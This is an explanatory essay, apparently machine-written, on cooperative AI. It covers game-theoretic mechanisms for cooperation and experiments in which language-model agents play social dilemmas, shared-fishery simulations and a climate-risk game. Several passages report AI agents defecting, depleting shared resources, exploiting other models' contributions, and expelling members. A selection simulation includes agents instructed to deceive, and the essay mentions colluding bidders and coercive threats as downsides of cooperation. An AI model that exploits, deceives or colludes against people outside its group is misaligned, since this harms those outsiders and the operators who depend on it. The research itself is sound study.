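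A rule called standing uses this extra information. Every agent begins in good standing and loses it by defecting on a partner in good standing, but not by defecting on one in bad standing. Two agents cooperate if both are in good standing and otherwise defect. If an agent can never regain its standing, the arithmetic is the same as for grim trigger. A defector gains 1 in the current round and loses 1 in every later round, so defecting brings no net gain when the chance of another round is at least 1/2. This assumes that news of the defection reaches every future partner.

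### Mediation

A mediator is a third party to which agents can delegate their decisions. Suppose the two operators can use a mediating program with a published rule. If both agents delegate to it, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that agent. Each agent can now cooperate, defect or delegate, and the table shows what the first agent gets from each option.

| First agent's choice | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects | Second agent delegates |
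|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the second agent chooses for itself, the mediator defects for the first agent, so delegating gives the same 3 or 1 as defecting. If the second agent delegates, the first gets 2 by delegating too but only 1 by defecting, because the mediator would then defect for the second agent. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than another choice and is sometimes better.

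The mediator's rule of defecting for a lone delegator is essential. If it always cooperated for whoever delegated, the dilemma would remain, because an agent could stay out, defect and get 3. Even with this rule, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent whose partner is sure to defect gets 1 whether it delegates or not.

### Contracts

The operators could instead sign a contract under which a defector pays the other side an amount t. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

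| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| **First agent defects** | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

The first agent gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting if the other agent cooperates. If the other agent defects, the first agent gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore the dominant action when t is greater than 1. If t is 2, for example, a lone defector gets 1 and its partner gets 2. Neither agent then has a reason to defect, so no payment needs to be made.

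The contract takes effect only if both agents sign it. Each can expect 2 with the contract and 1 without it, so each has good reason to sign. Requiring both to sign matters because, as Tewolde and colleagues note, earlier theoretical work showed that unilateral promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

### What the mechanisms require

| Mechanism | Requirements | Who else has power over the outcome |
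|---|---|---|
| **Repetition** | Agents that recognize each other, remember earlier rounds and expect more of them | Nobody |
| **Reputation** | Identities that persist from one partner to the next, and a reliable record of who did what to whom | Whoever keeps the record |
| **Mediation** | A third party that agents trust to follow its published rule | The mediator |
| **Contract** | Payoffs that agents can transfer, proof of what each agent did, and a way to enforce payment | Whoever enforces the contract |

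None of these mechanisms requires a common owner, but some give a third party part of the role of a central decision-maker. The mediator comes closest, since it chooses the actions of every agent that delegates to it. Its power is limited because it must follow a rule the agents know in advance, and they can decline to use it. A court or payment system that enforces a contract has to establish what each agent did, but it does not choose their actions. The keeper of a reputation record has no formal power over the agents, but an agent could lose its partners because of a false entry. When cooperation depends on repeated interaction, the agents do all the enforcing themselves.

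Repeated interaction and reputation both fail if an agent can drop its name after defecting and return under a new one. This is a serious weakness for software agents, which are easy to copy and rename. Contracts are of little use when an agent cannot transfer what it values.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that the mechanisms work in principle well beyond the prisoner's dilemma. In any one-shot game with an equilibrium that is worse for every agent than some other outcome, each mechanism allows an equilibrium with the payoffs of the better outcome. For repetition and reputation, this requires that further rounds be likely enough. The agents would also be willing to carry out their threats, though for reputation the proof of this requires records that include partners' partners. The theorem does not exclude bad equilibria, such as one in which all agents defect and reject any mediator or contract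 on offer.

### From tournaments to shared fisheries

Researchers have experimented with repetition the longest. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. One program, tit for tat, became famous for its success. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Tit for tat can never outscore its partner in a match, because it never defects first and answers each defection with only one of its own. It did well because it could settle into steady cooperation with many different partners.

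Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes, however. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns defecting from then on and average 1.5 a round. If the other player ignored the mistake and kept cooperating, both would go back to getting 2.

People wrote the rules that Axelrod's programs followed. Researchers later studied agents that learn from their own rewards. In one-shot dilemmas, these agents tend to defect more often as they learn, because defecting earns them more whatever their partner does. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect several standard learning methods to reach the worst outcome in the traveler's dilemma, where each agent gains by slightly undercutting the other.

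Language-model agents are trained on a great deal of human writing about cooperation, so they might be expected to do better. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested this with GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource. In one version, the agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what the others took, and then talk. The remaining fish double each month, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses for good if it falls below 5 tons.

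The agents can take 10 tons each a month indefinitely, since 50 tons remain and double to 100. If each takes 12, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons from a lake that holds 40, and they empty it. Each has caught about 32 tons in all, whereas taking 10 a month would have given it 120 over the year.

GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource for all 12 months in 53 percent of runs across the lake, a shared pasture and a polluted river. Claude 3 Opus managed 47 percent and GPT-4 Turbo 40 percent. Several models, including Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku, exhausted the resource in the first month of every run. According to Piatti and colleagues, most failures occurred because the models did not work out how their actions would affect the group later. If so, the agents failed even by selfish standards,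 because exhausting the resource also reduced their own future gains.

Conversation reduced overuse by 21 percent. Although talk is not binding, it can help agents in a repeated game agree on how much each may take. Agents also did much better when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Piatti and colleagues connect this instruction to a theory of moral reasoning. But according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the instruction also stated the largest sustainable catch, so the agents may have improved partly because they no longer had to calculate it.

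The cooperation that did develop was fragile. Piatti and colleagues gave a group of four GPT-4o agents three months to establish a norm. When a greedy newcomer was then added, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent. In some runs, however, the original agents talked the newcomer into taking less.

Later researchers let the agents create some of their own institutions. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) found that groups had the best survival and welfare when they elected leaders to set policy. The agents most often elected candidates who aimed at the group's reward. The leaders had only weak control, because they guided the discussion but each agent still chose its own catch.

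In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents govern themselves by writing laws as short programs and voting on them. Rehm tested eight models, with five runs each, in a version of the fishery where every agent needed 7 units a round to stay in the game. When the lake could easily support all five agents, all five survived the 12 rounds in 52.5 percent of runs without laws and 75 percent of runs with them, although the difference was not statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons.

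When the lake's sustainable yield shrank to enough for only four agents, self-government hardly helped. One of the 40 groups with laws avoided starvation, compared with none of the groups without them. The agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely agreed to it, passing only 1.6 percent of the bills whose preview named the agent to be removed. When one agent could enact laws alone, 6 of 40 groups avoided starvation, which was not a significant improvement. With a common reserve of 100 units, 11 groups avoided starvation, and 10 of them kept all five members.

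### Models that reason before they choose

Two papers from 2025 suggested that language models become less cooperative when they reason at length. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models from four developers with versions or settings designed for such reasoning. Each model played one-shot games 100 times. The table shows how many times it cooperated, first without extended reasoning and then with it.

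| Models | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version** | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3 and R1** | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking** | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

In the public goods game, each of four agents either kept its money or put it into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. A contributor got back only half of its own contribution, but the group gained. Making GPT-4o work through 15 reasoning steps reduced its cooperation from 96 to 33 percent. Because the model was the same, this is stronger evidence that reasoning caused the drop than the comparisons between different models provide. But the size of the effect varied greatly, and Claude's cooperation hardly changed.

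Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by exploiting GPT-4o's contributions, but GPT-4o then contributed less. With two of each model, cooperation fell below 50 percent. An individual operator might therefore prefer o1, even though operators would all earn less if they all chose it.

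*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) added the option of enforcement. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common pool. They could also join a group whose members could reward or punish each other, with each token spent buying a reward of 1 token or a fine of 3. Enforcement is itself a social dilemma, because every member benefits when free riders contribute more, but only the punisher spends tokens on the fine.

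Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment with a similar design. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and 69 percent of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. Other reasoning models failed in different ways, such as o3-mini, which on its low and medium settings mostly contributed a fixed amount of around 10 tokens, neither free riding nor cooperating fully. To enforce cooperation, every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people did the reverse.

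The results from Rehm's fishery only partly fit the conclusion that reasoning harms cooperation. Under severe scarcity, 11 of 40 groups avoided starvation with extended reasoning turned on, compared with 1 of 40 without it, but all 11 did so by removing members.

### The four mechanisms compared

Tewolde and colleagues studied whether mechanisms could produce cooperation among agents that pursue only their own interests. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which they ran with and without reasoning and counted as two models. They told every model to maximize its own points and gave the actions neutral names such as A0 and A1.

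The models played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above and three other games:

- In the public goods game, three agents each keep 1 point or put it into a pool, which grows by half before the agents share it equally.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two agents each pick a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. Otherwise the agent with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Two agents that pick 5 get 5 each, but one that switches to 4 gets 6, and repeated undercutting leads both down to 2.
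- In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest more with another, which decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate, but the second agent gets 20 by keeping everything.

For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round was 0.8, and agents saw the last three rounds. The basic reputation record showed agents what a partner had done in its own recent games, and the extended record added the history of that partner's partners. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and the winning design took effect. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions.

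The table converts their average payoffs to a scale on which 0 means that everyone defects and 100 that everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 10 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| **Repetition** | 77 | 36 | 33 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| **Reputation, basic record** | 41 | 4 | 17 | 67 | 32 | – |
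| **Reputation, extended record** | 36 | 2 | 10 | 43 | 23 | – |
| **Mediation** | 83 | 67 | 47 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| **Contract** | 84 | 71 | 88 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. These included two non-reasoning models, Qwen3-30B and Gemini without reasoning, so the gap that the 2025 papers had found between reasoning and non-reasoning models was no longer visible. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on examples of reasoning. The instructions may also partly explain the result. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal, whereas a model told to maximize its own points in a one-shot dilemma is following instructions when it defects.

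Contracts worked best on average, but the ranking varied by game. Repetition came first in the trust game but did poorly in the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game, where several models defected from the first round. Contracts had their biggest advantage in the public goods game. With three players, it is harder to punish one defector without also hurting a cooperator, but a contract can charge the defector directly.

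Another advantage of mediation and contracts was that one good proposal could serve the whole group. In most cases, at least one proposal won every agent's approval. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not reliably delegate, even to a well-designed mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that an action was dominant but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

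A group can have a high average score even when the points are divided unequally. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation gives. Claude's score varied widely between repetitions, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it shows that an agent can agree to a contract that makes it worse off.

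The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which the six models start with equal shares of users, who gradually switch over 1,000 steps to the models that earn more than average. Without a mechanism, this selection eliminated what little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it raised cooperation to nearly 100, because models that defected or handled the mechanism badly lost users. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this simulation for reputation, where agents keep changing partners.

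This is encouraging, since competitive pressure is usually a reason to expect defection. But the simulation only changed the shares of six existing models and did not let any of them learn. Real developers might build a model that exploits others more effectively than any of the six. The experiment also supplied honest mediators and free, perfect enforcement, which agents in an open market would have to find or pay for.

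### Why changing partners weakens cooperation

Scores were lower with reputation than with repetition, even though both give agents a history to consult and the same chance of further rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the score fell from 77 with repetition to 41 with the basic reputation record. An agent that keeps the same partner can respond to a defection itself, but when partners change, the response depends on strangers, who have to read the record correctly and decide whether the defection was justified.

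The models did this badly. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. That would be a sensible threat if they also rewarded cooperators, but they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. An agent therefore gained little from a good record. A few defectors could also reduce cooperation across the whole group, because an agent that punished them by defecting then looked like a defector to its next partner.

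The models' written reasoning fits this account. Under the reputation mechanism, they mentioned uncertainty about the other agents' intentions or strategies in 58 percent of their explanations, far more than under the other mechanisms. They mentioned reciprocity in some explanations under repetition but in none under reputation.

The extended record should have allowed agents to tell cheats from punishers, but agents cooperated less with it than without it. Models may handle long, nested histories poorly. In the prisoner's dilemma with the extended record, showing two past rounds instead of three raised the score from 36 to 54. Under reputation, agents also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The models were evidently not calculating the value of a good reputation the way the proof assumes. Tewolde and colleagues suggest testing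 systems that tell agents explicitly which actions count as good or bad.

### Agents that read each other's code

Unlike people, software agents can also show each other their programs before they act. Moshe Tennenholtz, who had earlier worked with Shoham on traffic laws for robots, introduced the term program equilibrium in 2004. Each principal submits a program that takes the other program's code as input and then chooses an action. The programs are in equilibrium if neither principal can gain by submitting a different one.

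Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the simplest cooperative example, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both principals submit this program, each gets 2. A principal that submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. This makes cooperation an equilibrium in a game the programs play only once. The test is fragile, however, because two programs that behave identically will defect on each other if one contains an extra comment.

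In later designs, a program's choice depends on what the other program does. Some programs cooperate only if they can prove that the other will cooperate. Oesterheld proposed a simpler program that cooperates with probability 1 percent and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but at every level there is a 1 percent chance that the program cooperates without starting another simulation, and the levels above then copy it. A program that always defects against this one gets 3 with probability 0.01 and 1 with probability 0.99, an average of 1.02, compared with 2 for cooperating.

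The behavior of such programs can be hard to foresee. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that some designs that look likely to defect against each other cooperate, while others do the reverse. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analyzing opponents' code was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the most successful programs ignored it.

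Language models are much better at reading programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to predict from a program's code whether the program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88 percent of the time, and disguising all the names in the code made little difference. They then had agents write programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and revise them after seeing the opponent's previous version. The agents' programs soon stopped inspecting the opponent's code during play and used variants of tit for tat instead. Repeated play therefore explains much of the cooperation in this experiment.

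In simulations of selection among agents playing the prisoner's dilemma, a population instructed to cooperate honestly was stable, but so was a population instructed to deceive. In a more complex game about collecting coins, agents that simply maximized their own payoff displaced both types.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner assumed that agents could see each other's code perfectly. Outside an experiment, an agent would also need assurance that the program it has read is the one that will run, which may require a trusted third party. A language model's own decisions are even harder to inspect, because they depend on billions of numerical weights that nobody can read like a program. Such an agent can use program equilibrium only if it lets a short program make the decision and commits to the result.

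## What cooperative AI research aims at

Contracts, mediators and readable programs can all make cooperation rational, but an agent still has to understand the proposed arrangement and get others to join it. In 2020 Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, and seven colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed a research field devoted to such abilities. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* defines the field as research aimed at helping individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare.

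The definition includes tools that help people cooperate, as well as agents that cooperate with each other. Translation software, for example, helps two people who share no language make a deal, and a navigation app might spread traffic over several routes so everyone gets home sooner. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the perspective of an individual, who wants to do well in dealings with others, from that of a planner, who wants a whole population to do well and can change the rules.

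Proponents of cooperative AI research thought machine learning had neglected cooperation. Its famous successes in chess, Go and poker came in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. In a rough keyword count, 10 to 15 percent of machine-learning papers' citations to multiagent work were to research on pure conflict, compared with 2 percent for economics papers and 4 percent for other multiagent research.

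### Four abilities

Dafoe and colleagues divide the requirements for cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrate these requirements with small games in which agents fail because one is missing.

Understanding means taking account of what other agents will do and of the beliefs and preferences behind their actions. Suppose two researchers each choose between problems C and D. The first likes both equally but wants to work on the same one as the second. The second prefers C whatever the first chooses.

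| | Second works on C | Second works on D |
|---|---|---|
| **First works on C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **First works on D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Both do best if they meet at C. But if the first researcher doesn't know the second's tastes and thinks the second is equally likely to choose C or D, it expects 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D. It picks D and ends up with 0, while the second gets 0.5. A self-driving car faces a similar problem when it must judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.

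Communication helps when agents know each other's preferences but not each other's plans. Suppose two hunters can catch a stag together, which is worth 1 to each, or hunt hares, which are worth 0. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets −1.2. If each thinks the other is equally likely to choose stag or hare, hunting the stag is worth −0.1 on average, so both may hunt hares. If one says "stag" and the other believes it, both will hunt the stag, and the speaker has no reason to switch to hares. A car might likewise warn the vehicles behind it about debris.

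Talk is less useful when interests conflict. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other. If both swerve, each gets a payoff of 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If neither swerves, both get 0. Each driver wants to announce that they will go straight, but each has a reason to ignore the other's announcement.

Commitment, the ability to make a promise or threat that others can rely on, can settle which agent gives way. If two drivers are heading straight at each other and one can prove that it has locked its steering wheel, the other does better to swerve. In ordinary traffic, a car that wants to cross several lanes may need another car to make room, and the other will do so only if it is sure that the first will change lanes.

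Institutions are the rules and social structures within which agents deal with each other. They include conventions, informal norms that people enforce through disapproval, and formal systems such as courts. For example, a charge for driving at busy times can reduce traffic jams that no single driver could prevent, however good they were at predicting, signaling or keeping promises. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions, which changes the game agents are playing, is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

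### How this differs from alignment

Dafoe and colleagues use the term "AI alignment" for the problem of getting a machine's preferences to match what its principal intends. They call this a vertical problem because the principal's wishes take priority over the machine's. Cooperative AI deals mainly with horizontal problems, in which the wishes of several principals all count.

Aligning each agent with its own operator, the vertical problem, does not solve the horizontal problem of getting agents to cooperate with each other. If the two routing agents in the prisoner's dilemma each served their operator perfectly, both would defect, and both operators would be worse off than if the agents had cooperated. Neither agent would be faulty by the standards of alignment research.

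Cooperative AI research takes the agents' basic preferences as given, so it does not correct an agent that pursues something its principal never wanted. Better cooperative skills might even help such an agent find partners.

### The downsides its founders saw

Dafoe and colleagues warned that cooperation can hurt people outside the cooperating group. Reputation systems on hidden websites help criminals trade with each other, and bidders in an auction can agree to keep prices down. For this reason, societies forbid some forms of cooperation, such as students sharing answers in an exam.

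Another worry is that agents can use the same abilities to coerce others. An agent that understands what others want also learns where they are vulnerable, and one that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. The driver who locks the steering wheel prevents a crash but also gets a payoff of 1.5 and leaves the other driver with 0.5.

Cooperation also often depends on coercion and rivalry. A contract works partly because a court will punish whoever breaks it, and competition between groups is one of the main reasons people learned to cooperate within them. It may therefore be hard to train agents to cooperate without also making them better at coercing and competing.

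Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to make people better off overall. More cooperation by definition directly benefits those who cooperate, and they think this benefit will often outweigh the indirect harm to others. They also expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons, while gains in cooperative skill add up. Finally, they argue from history that larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have been more effective than smaller, rivalrous ones.

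The hypothesis depends heavily on the gains being widely shared. A person with no agent gets none of the direct benefit, and in Anthropic's market a stronger model got a much better price than a weaker one for the same bike. Dafoe and colleagues did not settle when the harm to outsiders would outweigh the benefits. They suggested looking for abilities that favor cooperation over coercion. For example, contracts that need everyone's consent may be safer than commitments that one side can make alone, and an agent can ignore a channel used only for talk if listening doesn't benefit it.

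### Skill, willingness and habit

An agent has the skill of cooperating if it can work out which joint actions would leave everyone in the group better off and can help bring them about. It can have this skill without using it for anyone else's benefit. An agent is willing to cooperate if it will take part in such actions even when it could gain by refusing. A habit of generosity is different from both, because an agent with this habit gives about the same amount whether or not giving helps anyone.

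Agents can have one of these without the others. A model that defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma but proposes a good contract when given the chance has the skill to cooperate but not the willingness. The models that emptied the simulated lake in the first month may have been willing to share but unable to foresee how their catches would affect the fish population.

When six copies of one model play a game that rewards giving, all three can lead every agent to give its share, so the group succeeds. To tell the three apart, an experimenter has to change the stakes or the partners and see whether the giving changes.

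### A game in which giving sometimes pays

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that earlier researchers designed to study climate change. Six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool, and then everyone sees what the others gave. The pool never pays anything back. If it reaches 120 units by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with a probability p that they know from the start.

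An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 a round. If everyone gives that much, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody gives, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, which is 40(1 − p) on average.

| Risk of losing everything | Average kept if nobody gives | Kept if everyone gives 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 40 | 20 |
| **10%** | 36 | 20 |
| **50%** | 20 | 20 |
| **90%** | 4 | 20 |

The two outcomes are equally good when 40(1 − p) = 20, so p = 1/2. The group does best with no contributions if the risk is lower than that, and with a pool of exactly 120 if it is higher.

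The same threshold applies to a single player whose five partners each give 20. Their gifts total 100, so the group reaches 120 only if the player also gives 20. The player keeps 20 if it gives and 40(1 − p) on average if it refuses. If the partners give nothing, the player cannot reach 120 even by giving all 40 of its units, so anything it gives is wasted. When the risk is above one half, the game therefore has some equilibria in which the group exactly meets the target and one in which nobody gives, much like the choice between stag and hare.

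These calculations assume that players care only about their average earnings. A very cautious player might prefer a guaranteed 20 to a 90 percent chance of 40, so giving when the risk is 10 percent does not prove that an agent has misjudged the stakes. When the risk is zero, every unit in the pool is lost, so neither caution nor kindness can justify giving, and an agent that still gives is showing good evidence of habit.

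### What five models did

Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five developers, all of the kind a company might use to run many agents at once. Six copies of a model played together, ten times at each of eleven risk levels. The researchers then changed the prompt in several ways. In one version they removed the dramatic wording and told each agent that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows the average number of units each agent gave, out of 40.

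| Model | Original prompt, 0% risk | 10% | 90% | Goal stated, 0% risk | 10% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

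With the original prompt, four of the five models gave about as much at zero risk as they did when the danger was real. GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing at zero risk but about 20 at every other level, so its giving depended on whether there was a risk but not on how large it was. People who played the game in earlier research behaved quite differently. Half of the human groups collected enough at a risk of 90 percent, but none did at 10 percent.

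When the goal was stated, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk, and Qwen gave much less than before. But Claude and Gemini still gave a full share at a risk of 10 percent, where giving nothing would have earned the group far more on average. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving a full share at high risk. Stating the goal barely changed how much Grok gave.

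A group's success rate doesn't measure how much its agents waste. With the original prompt, Gemini and Grok groups reached the target of 120 units in every game. Gemini's agents each gave almost exactly 2 units a round. Grok's groups typically passed the target around the seventh round, and each agent then gave another 13 units that were not needed. Across all risk levels, the Grok agents lost 80 percent of what they could have earned, compared with 21 percent for Gemini.

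In Qwen's groups, by contrast, the agents gave 2 units a round for nine rounds, but almost all gave nothing in the last round, so only 2 of 110 groups reached the target. Every group would have succeeded if each agent had repeated its previous move.

In a repeat of the experiment, Huynh and colleagues asked one agent in each group to compare two plans: giving 2 units every round and reaching the target, or giving nothing and missing it. Three of the models usually identified the plan with the higher average payoff. Claude did so every time, Gemini 99 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, 97 percent of these models' answers in the first and fifth rounds were that giving nothing paid more. Yet the agents that answered gave an average of 20.1 units in those games, compared with 20.3 at a risk of 90 percent.

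This gap suggests the models had knowledge they did not use when they played. It is weaker evidence than the giving at zero risk, since a cautious agent could answer correctly and still prefer to pay for safety. The question also spelled out both outcomes, so the agent did not have to do the harder task of predicting how its partners would respond.

### Fixed partners and mixed groups

Huynh and colleagues also placed one agent among five partners that followed simple scripts. If the partners always give nothing, the group cannot reach the target, and if they always give 4, the group reaches it without the agent's help. In both cases the agent earns most by giving nothing. But nobody had told the agents that their partners followed scripts, so they might reasonably have given something while they found out.

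A stricter test measures how much an agent gives once its choice can no longer affect the outcome. With partners who give nothing, the pool usually can't be filled after the sixth round, because six players can add at most 96 units in the last four rounds. With partners who always give 4 units, the pool is already full by then. The table shows the average number of units an agent gave before and after that point.

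| Partners and timing | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partners give nothing, before that point** | 7.7 | 13.6 | 8.5 | 17.8 | 19.6 |
| **Partners give nothing, after it** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| **Partners always give 4, before that point** | 14.2 | 10.9 | 4.5 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| **Partners always give 4, after it** | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 16.2 |

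Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost entirely stopped giving, so they were not unconditionally generous. They responded to the state of the pool but mostly ignored the level of risk. With partners who each gave a fair share, a model's best total contribution jumps from 0 to 20 at a risk of one half, but no model changed its total by more than 2 units between low and high risk.

Qwen and Grok kept giving when it was pointless, which looks more like a fixed habit. Some of this may be poor arithmetic, though, because the prompt listed every past contribution but not the running total. Grok's giving also depended on the prompt's wording. Its average contribution fell from about 35 units to about 21 when Huynh and colleagues paraphrased the prompt without changing any rule.

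Behavior that works among copies of one model can fail in a group of different models. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target of 120 units. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 groups did, because five fair shares of 20 plus Qwen's usual 18 come to 118. Groups of Claude or Grok agents could still reach the target with a Qwen agent because they gave more than they needed to. Adding one Grok agent to five Qwen agents was also enough for most groups to reach the target, but it left the Grok agent worse off.

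Within a group, the agent that gives less keeps more, so the effect of competition between models depends on which agents they compete with. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that copy whichever model earns more. In a population of six, all in one group, copying favored Qwen, and at a risk of 90 percent the groups reached the target less often than if the models had been picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, copying favored Gemini at moderate and high risk, because Qwen agents were often grouped together and missed the target.

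### Why models give here and defect elsewhere

These results seem to contradict the finding of Tewolde and colleagues that recent models almost always defect in one-shot dilemmas. Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts, since Tewolde and colleagues gave their models a selfish goal and neutrally named actions. The original prompt in the risk game did not specify what the player should want, but it called the pool a "climate account" and the loss a "disaster". It also said that the group "must" reach the target, and twice that this came to 2 units a round.

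Huynh and colleagues changed these features separately. Replacing the dramatic words with neutral ones preserved most of the giving at zero risk. Removing the two hints about equal shares did not reduce giving by any model, and Qwen's average rose from 18 units to about 35. Adding the selfish goal to the neutral wording had by far the largest effect at zero risk. The risk game also most resembles a one-shot prisoner's dilemma at zero risk, because giving lowers an agent's payoff whatever the others do. When given a selfish goal, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models mostly acted selfishly in both experiments.

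When the risk is above zero, the games themselves differ. Defection is always the better choice in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but giving may be the better choice in the risk game, depending on the risk and the player's partners. An agent that defaults to an equal split when the calculation gets complicated would look selfish in one game and generous in the other.

The prompt cannot explain everything, since the reasoning model o1-mini contributed little to a public goods game even when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal. The two experiments on selfish goals also used different models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other. Huynh and colleagues tried only one version of the goal, so they could not tell whether the agents responded to its selfishness or just to having a clear goal. Asking agents to maximize the group's earnings would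 help separate these two explanations, since an agent with that goal should also give nothing at zero risk.

### Unreliable informants and scattered facts

Players in the risk game cannot talk, so the game does not test communication. Two of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments on multiagent systems tested how Claude models handle information from other agents.

In one experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions about things it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that this might happen. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them. For example, if one scout reported a clear road and two others reported a jam on it, the agent had reason to discount the first scout from then on.

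The other experiment tested whether agents could combine what they knew. Groups of four discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. The facts all four shared pointed to the wrong option, and the facts pointing to the right one were scattered among them. Suppose everyone knows three strengths of candidate A, and each agent also knows a different strength of candidate B. Each agent sees A ahead by three to one, but B is ahead by four to three once they put their facts together.

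| Test | Claude Mythos 5 | Other Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct routes despite a lying scout** | About 85% | As low as 62% for the Sonnet models |
| **Groups choosing the better option from scattered facts** | About 85% | 17–36% |
| **One agent choosing with all the facts** | Near 100% | Near 100% |

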